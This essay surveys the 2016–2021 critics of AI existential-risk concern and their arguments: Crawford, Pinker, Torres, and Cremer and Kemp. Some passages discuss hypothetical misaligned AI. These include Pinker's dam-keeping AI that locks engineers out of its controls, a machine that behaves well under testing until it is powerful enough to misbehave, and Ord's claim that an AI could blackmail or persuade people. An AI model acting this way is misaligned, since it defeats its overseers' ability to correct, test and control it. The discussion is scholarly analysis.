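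The timing is strong evidence that ChatGPT set off the surge, but it doesn't explain why governments responded to this particular worry. A chatbot that writes essays could just as easily have led to a summit on schools, copyright or unemployment. Schopmans (2026), in *The global governance of … what exactly?*, argues that competing groups of experts shaped what governments understood AI to be and which problems they thought it caused. On that view, ChatGPT created a demand for explanations, and people who had spent years preparing one had an advantage.

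Britain offers a rough test of how much the donors and institutes influenced policy. By 2021 its government had read Dafoe and Russell and acknowledged the risk of non-aligned AI in writing, but the two tasks it set on the subject came at the end of a list. Two years later it hosted a summit on AI safety. The donors and institutes can take some credit or blame for making the idea available, but it had so little effect before ChatGPT appeared that they probably could not have brought about the summit by themselves.

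Even then, officials did not fully adopt Bostrom's version. In a later paper on the most advanced models, the UK Government wrote that a system's risks came from its capabilities and how people used it, and that a model could be dangerous without matching humans at every task. This position let ministers prepare for serious harm without deciding whether general AI was coming.

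## Elite critics and the dispute over present and future harms

By 2021 the argument that AI could cause human extinction had reached professors, editors and ministers, but many of them rejected it. Some critics thought it drew attention away from people whom software was already hurting. Others thought it rested on a mistaken view of intelligence, or on an ethic that a small group had no right to impose on everyone else.

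### Crawford and the charge of distraction

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, made the first charge in June 2016 in *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, an opinion article for *The New York Times*. She complained that Musk's and Bostrom's warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, and called such talk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

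One of Crawford's examples was COMPAS, a program for scoring defendants that ProPublica had investigated a month earlier. According to the *New York Times* article, the program was twice as likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly flag white defendants as low risk. The company kept its formulas secret, so judges could do little to find out why. Crawford's closing lines, which Boing Boing reprinted, said that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps a new apex predator, but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

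That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) also argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of AI systems already in use. Their article, *There is a blind spot in AI research*, appeared in *Nature* eight days after the White House report on AI.

The charge assumes that existing systems do serious harm, that money and attention are limited, and that the resources devoted to superintelligence would otherwise have gone to the people those systems harm. The first two claims are hard to dispute, but the third is much less certain. Open Philanthropy compared AI risk with causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so money it didn't spend on AI risk might well have gone to malaria nets rather than audits of court software.

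Crawford's remark about affluent white men may explain why some dangers get attention sooner than others. It doesn't bear on whether the existential risk from AI is real, since extinction would kill the poor too.

### Pinker on intelligence and ambition

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, probably had the largest audience of any critic in these years. Bill Gates, who had earlier recommended *Superintelligence*, called Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) his new favourite book of all time, which shows how little can be inferred about famous people's beliefs from the books they recommend.

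Pinker made his own version of the distraction argument in a newspaper essay adapted from the book. He wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that exotic scenarios make climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. He compared the fear of AI with the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many experts expected to cause chaos on 1 January 2000. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but countries that had hardly prepared had no problems either.

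Pinker's main objection was that people who expect machines to take over confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans because evolution is competitive and gave our ancestors a drive to defeat rivals along with the ability to reason. A designed machine need not have that drive. Pinker had already made this point in 2015, when he suggested that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. Shermer repeated it approvingly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017). Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his fullest statement of the argument.

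Bostrom would have agreed with that sentence, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. He and Pinker disagreed about what a machine might do without any lust for power. Pinker mentioned an AI whose job is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. If engineers decided to drain the reservoir for repairs, the machine could keep the water at that level by locking them out of the controls, if it were able to. A machine with that goal and enough skill at planning would therefore have a reason to lock them out, even if it had no ambition.

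Pinker called this version of the worry self-refuting. He thought it assumed people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. It also assumed a machine that could work out how to rewire brains but would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

Pinker's own reasoning weakens the point about misunderstanding. If being smart is different from wanting something, the machine at the dam could know that nobody wants a flooded town and still give the town no weight. Pinker answered that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence rather than a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. Melanie Mitchell made a related objection to Russell in 2019. But a machine can balance only the goals it has, and Russell was worried about the goals people fail to give it.

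His point about testing is better. Engineers do test what they build, and they can usually fix a fault that shows up early. Testing would fail if a machine behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave, or if competition led developers to skip the tests. Neither is far-fetched, but anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that at least one is likely.

Pinker also denied that intelligence is a single substance that a machine could accumulate without limit. He argued that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, and that a faster processor does not speed up those tests. This is a much stronger objection to a sudden intelligence explosion than to machines overtaking people over several decades. He added that without human cooperation a hostile AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat". Ord replied that a machine with internet access could pay, blackmail or persuade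 people to cooperate.

Pinker was confident partly because of the AI systems of the time, which he described as idiot savants with little ability to handle problems they were not set up to solve. This was fair in 2018, but general-purpose language models soon made it obsolete.

He also warned that false alarms can cause catastrophes. Fear of a nonexistent Soviet missile lead set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the possibility of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of intelligence, and some existential risk researchers came to share it.

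### Torres and the arithmetic of the far future

Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, had written a book in defence of longtermism and spent several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before turning against the idea. Torres's attack appeared in July 2021 as Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). One part of it concerns a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill:

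1. A life in the far future counts as much as a life today.
2. Suppose that 100 trillion people are still to be born if humanity survives.
3. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 trillion × 0.00000001 = 1 million lives on average.
4. That tiny reduction is therefore as valuable as saving a million people who are alive now.

Torres asked readers to imagine Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons, one that would save a million living people and one that would make that tiny reduction. By their reasoning, they would have to toss a coin. With larger estimates of the future population, they should let the living people die. Torres feared that rich and powerful people could use such calculations to excuse their neglect of poverty and climate change, or even to excuse atrocities. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's main donors, had already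 said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario.

Torres was right that the arithmetic can justify appalling trades, but quoted Bostrom selectively. Torres cited Bostrom's statement that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three, and four" but left out its opening words, which limit the claim to "standard utilitarians". Torres also quoted Bostrom's description of a collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but in the next sentence Bostrom suggested that people should perhaps regard both a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad.

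In *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, a reply to an earlier short book by Torres, Belfield accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argued that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, avoided them. Ord had given reasons to prevent extinction that did not depend on counting people not yet born.

Torres's objection applies much more strongly to people who would worry about AI however small the risk was than to people who think the risk is large. About 7.9 billion people were alive in 2021. If AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone within their lifetimes, the expected number of deaths would be 79 million, which would make the risk urgent even without counting future generations. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected number would be about eight, and only the enormous number of people who might live in the far future could make the risk a priority.

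### Cremer and Kemp on who decides

The most detailed criticism came from inside the field. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) agreed that scholars should study human extinction, but objected to what they called the "techno-utopian approach", by which they meant a combination of the belief that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, the view that the best world contains the greatest total well-being, and longtermism.

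They argued that this outlook had shaped the definition of existential risk. Under Bostrom's early definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches an advanced stage of technology. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would then count as an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

Few people seem to share the outlook behind that definition. Cremer and Kemp cited a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They conceded that an unpopular view may still be correct, but objected that its supporters were advising governments about risks that everyone would bear.

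Cremer and Kemp doubted Ord's estimate because it relied on a survey of AI researchers, but they did not tell people to stop worrying about AI. They asked why somebody who considered AI the greatest danger of the century would recommend research on making it safe rather than a halt to its development. They suspected that many scholars in the field either thought technological progress was unstoppable or wanted the future it promised.

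They also feared the remedies. In one paper, Bostrom had discussed a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can stop anyone about to build a devastating weapon. The case was hypothetical, but he published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them, and that a threat to the whole species would be the best excuse for doing so. They wanted citizens' assemblies to examine any drastic proposal first.

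One reader objected that future generations, who have the most to lose from extinction, can't attend a citizens' assembly. An assembly also might not reduce concern about AI. Most Americans had already told pollsters that AI requires careful management, so an assembly could easily have asked for stricter controls than Ord did. The charge of being undemocratic is a good reason to change who makes the decisions, but it doesn't rebut the argument that AI is dangerous.

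Cremer's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described how colleagues had received the paper. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Several funders replied publicly that they would not hold the paper against its authors, and one offered to pay for more criticism. Even so, a young researcher who depends on one or two donors may keep quiet without being threatened. Some of the field's apparent agreement about AI may have come from such caution.

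### Attempts at reconciliation

Other researchers tried to end the quarrel between people who worked on present harms and people who worked on future ones. Baum (2016), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October, argued that some actions would help with both. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, named the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed a different division, between people who develop AI because it is intellectually interesting and people who want it to benefit society. Crawford and Russell would then be allies, although their shared aim would not settle how to divide a research budget.

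In 2019, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to see a gap between the two sets of problems, because they had many connections. Brian Christian based a book on a similar idea the following year.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" caused much of the confusion. Their example was Oren Etzioni's attempt to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Bostrom had never claimed that it would come soon. He and Etzioni disagreed about whether it was important and useful to work on the problem now.

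Prunkl and Whittlestone replaced "near-term" and "long-term" with four separate scales:

- **Capabilities:** how advanced the AI is.
- **Impacts:** how far into the future its effects reach.
- **Certainty:** how well people understand those effects.
- **Extremity:** how large the effects are.

The software that scores defendants shows why the scales are useful. It can cause an immediate error in one case and a slow change in the courts, and neither resembles the machine that Bostrom feared:

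| | A wrong score today | Courts after decades of relying on scores | A future machine that resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Simple existing software | Much the same software | Far beyond the AI of 2020 |
| Impacts | A defendant stays in jail this month | Lasting inequality, and judges who no longer question the scores | Possibly permanent |
| Certainty | ProPublica measured the errors | Plausible, but hard to measure in advance | Speculative |
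| Extremity | Grave for one person | Serious for large groups | Could affect everyone |

Cases in the middle column are easy to overlook because researchers who study present harms may find the effects too distant to measure, and those who study superintelligence may find the software too simple to be interesting. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting these cases, and focused much of their own work on them.

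Their scheme also describes the disagreement more precisely. Open Philanthropy looked for problems that would affect more people more deeply, so it gave priority to extremity. The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave priority to certainty when he compared fear of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The two sides were mostly arguing about how much certainty a donor should give up to address a larger possible harm, which the scales can't determine.

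AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, later rejected the hope that the two perspectives could easily be reconciled. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp wrote that the two would stay at odds as long as longtermists used calculations in which extinction outweighs everything else. This criticism of the calculations is fair, but most donors did not follow them so strictly. Effective altruist grants up to 2022 still went mostly to global health.

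### Evidence on the distraction claim

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of Crawford's claim in three survey experiments, published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of harm to society now, or as a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about it, but no less about immediate harms. In all three experiments, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

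These results are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry less about the other. They don't show how money and time are divided between the two. A newspaper reader can worry about both, but a foundation can't give the same $1 million to two projects. A minister has limited time for meetings, and a doctoral student usually chooses one subject. The experiments also took place after ChatGPT's release and measured what people said soon after reading a headline, while Crawford was writing about researchers and donors in 2016.

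Evidence from 2016–2021 suggests that concern about existential risk did not displace much attention to present harms. The share of AI articles in American newspapers that discussed ethics rose sharply in 2018, and by 2021–2022 three leading newspapers mentioned bias or inequality far more often than any threat to human existence. By Kelsey Piper's count, about 50 people worked full time on technical safety in 2018. Two machine learning conferences that year had a combined 2,652 authors, so even if all 50 would otherwise have studied bias, the field as a whole would have changed little.

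It is harder to judge whether concern about existential risk distracted donors from present harms. Open Philanthropy gave an average of about $31 million a year for AI from 2015 to 2021. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, got about $200,000 a year from the Ford Foundation in 2019 and 2020. This gap doesn't show that one cause took money from the other, because they had different donors. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, Ford gave the league $1.33 million over three years, more than twice as much per year as before. That increase doesn't rule out distraction either, since Ford might have given even more without those headlines.

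Settling the question would require knowing what donors, officials and researchers would have done otherwise. Records of the proposals that Open Philanthropy rejected would help. Researchers could also compare computer science departments that received its grants with similar ones that did not, to see whether work on fairness shrank in the departments with grants. Nobody seems to have done this for 2016–2021.

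Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, claim that predictions of doom shift the focus of governance from present problems to speculative ones. But they analysed three manifesto-like texts, which can show what advocates wanted but can't establish whether governments changed their focus. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic misuse.

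Concern about existential risk could still distract from present harms by changing what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared two American documents. Safety included protection from discrimination in the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, but mainly meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses in a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. If a government sets up a safety office with a fixed budget, the definition it chooses will determine which problems the staff study, even if the public remains equally worried about all of them.

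### What the criticism of 2021 says about the worry's influence

In 2016 Crawford complained about famous men, donations and conferences. By 2021 the critics were also complaining about access to governments. Cremer and Kemp noted that a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks, that Boris Johnson had referred to Ord while prime minister, and that a London think tank was passing existential risk scholars' advice to British officials. They also listed the field's rich donors.

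In *Against longtermism*, Torres suggested that hardly any other belief system had so much power while being so little known outside elite universities and Silicon Valley. The criticism was therefore a sign of longtermism's growing influence among elites, and it was so sharp partly because the public knew so little about the idea.

Other evidence supports the critics' claims of influence, although critics have a reason to exaggerate the power of what they oppose. The British government promised to take the risk of non-aligned AI seriously in September 2021, two months after Torres's first essay. The influence they described also extended beyond AI. Cremer and Kemp counted $99 million from Open Philanthropy for biosecurity and pandemics, and the UN report concerned existential risks in general.

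The critics had a fairly small audience at first. Torres's first essay appeared in a left-wing magazine, and Cremer and Kemp released their paper as a working paper. By May 2023, Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* introduced Torres as having recently become a prominent critic. In September 2024, Cremer and Kemp's paper reappeared as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*.
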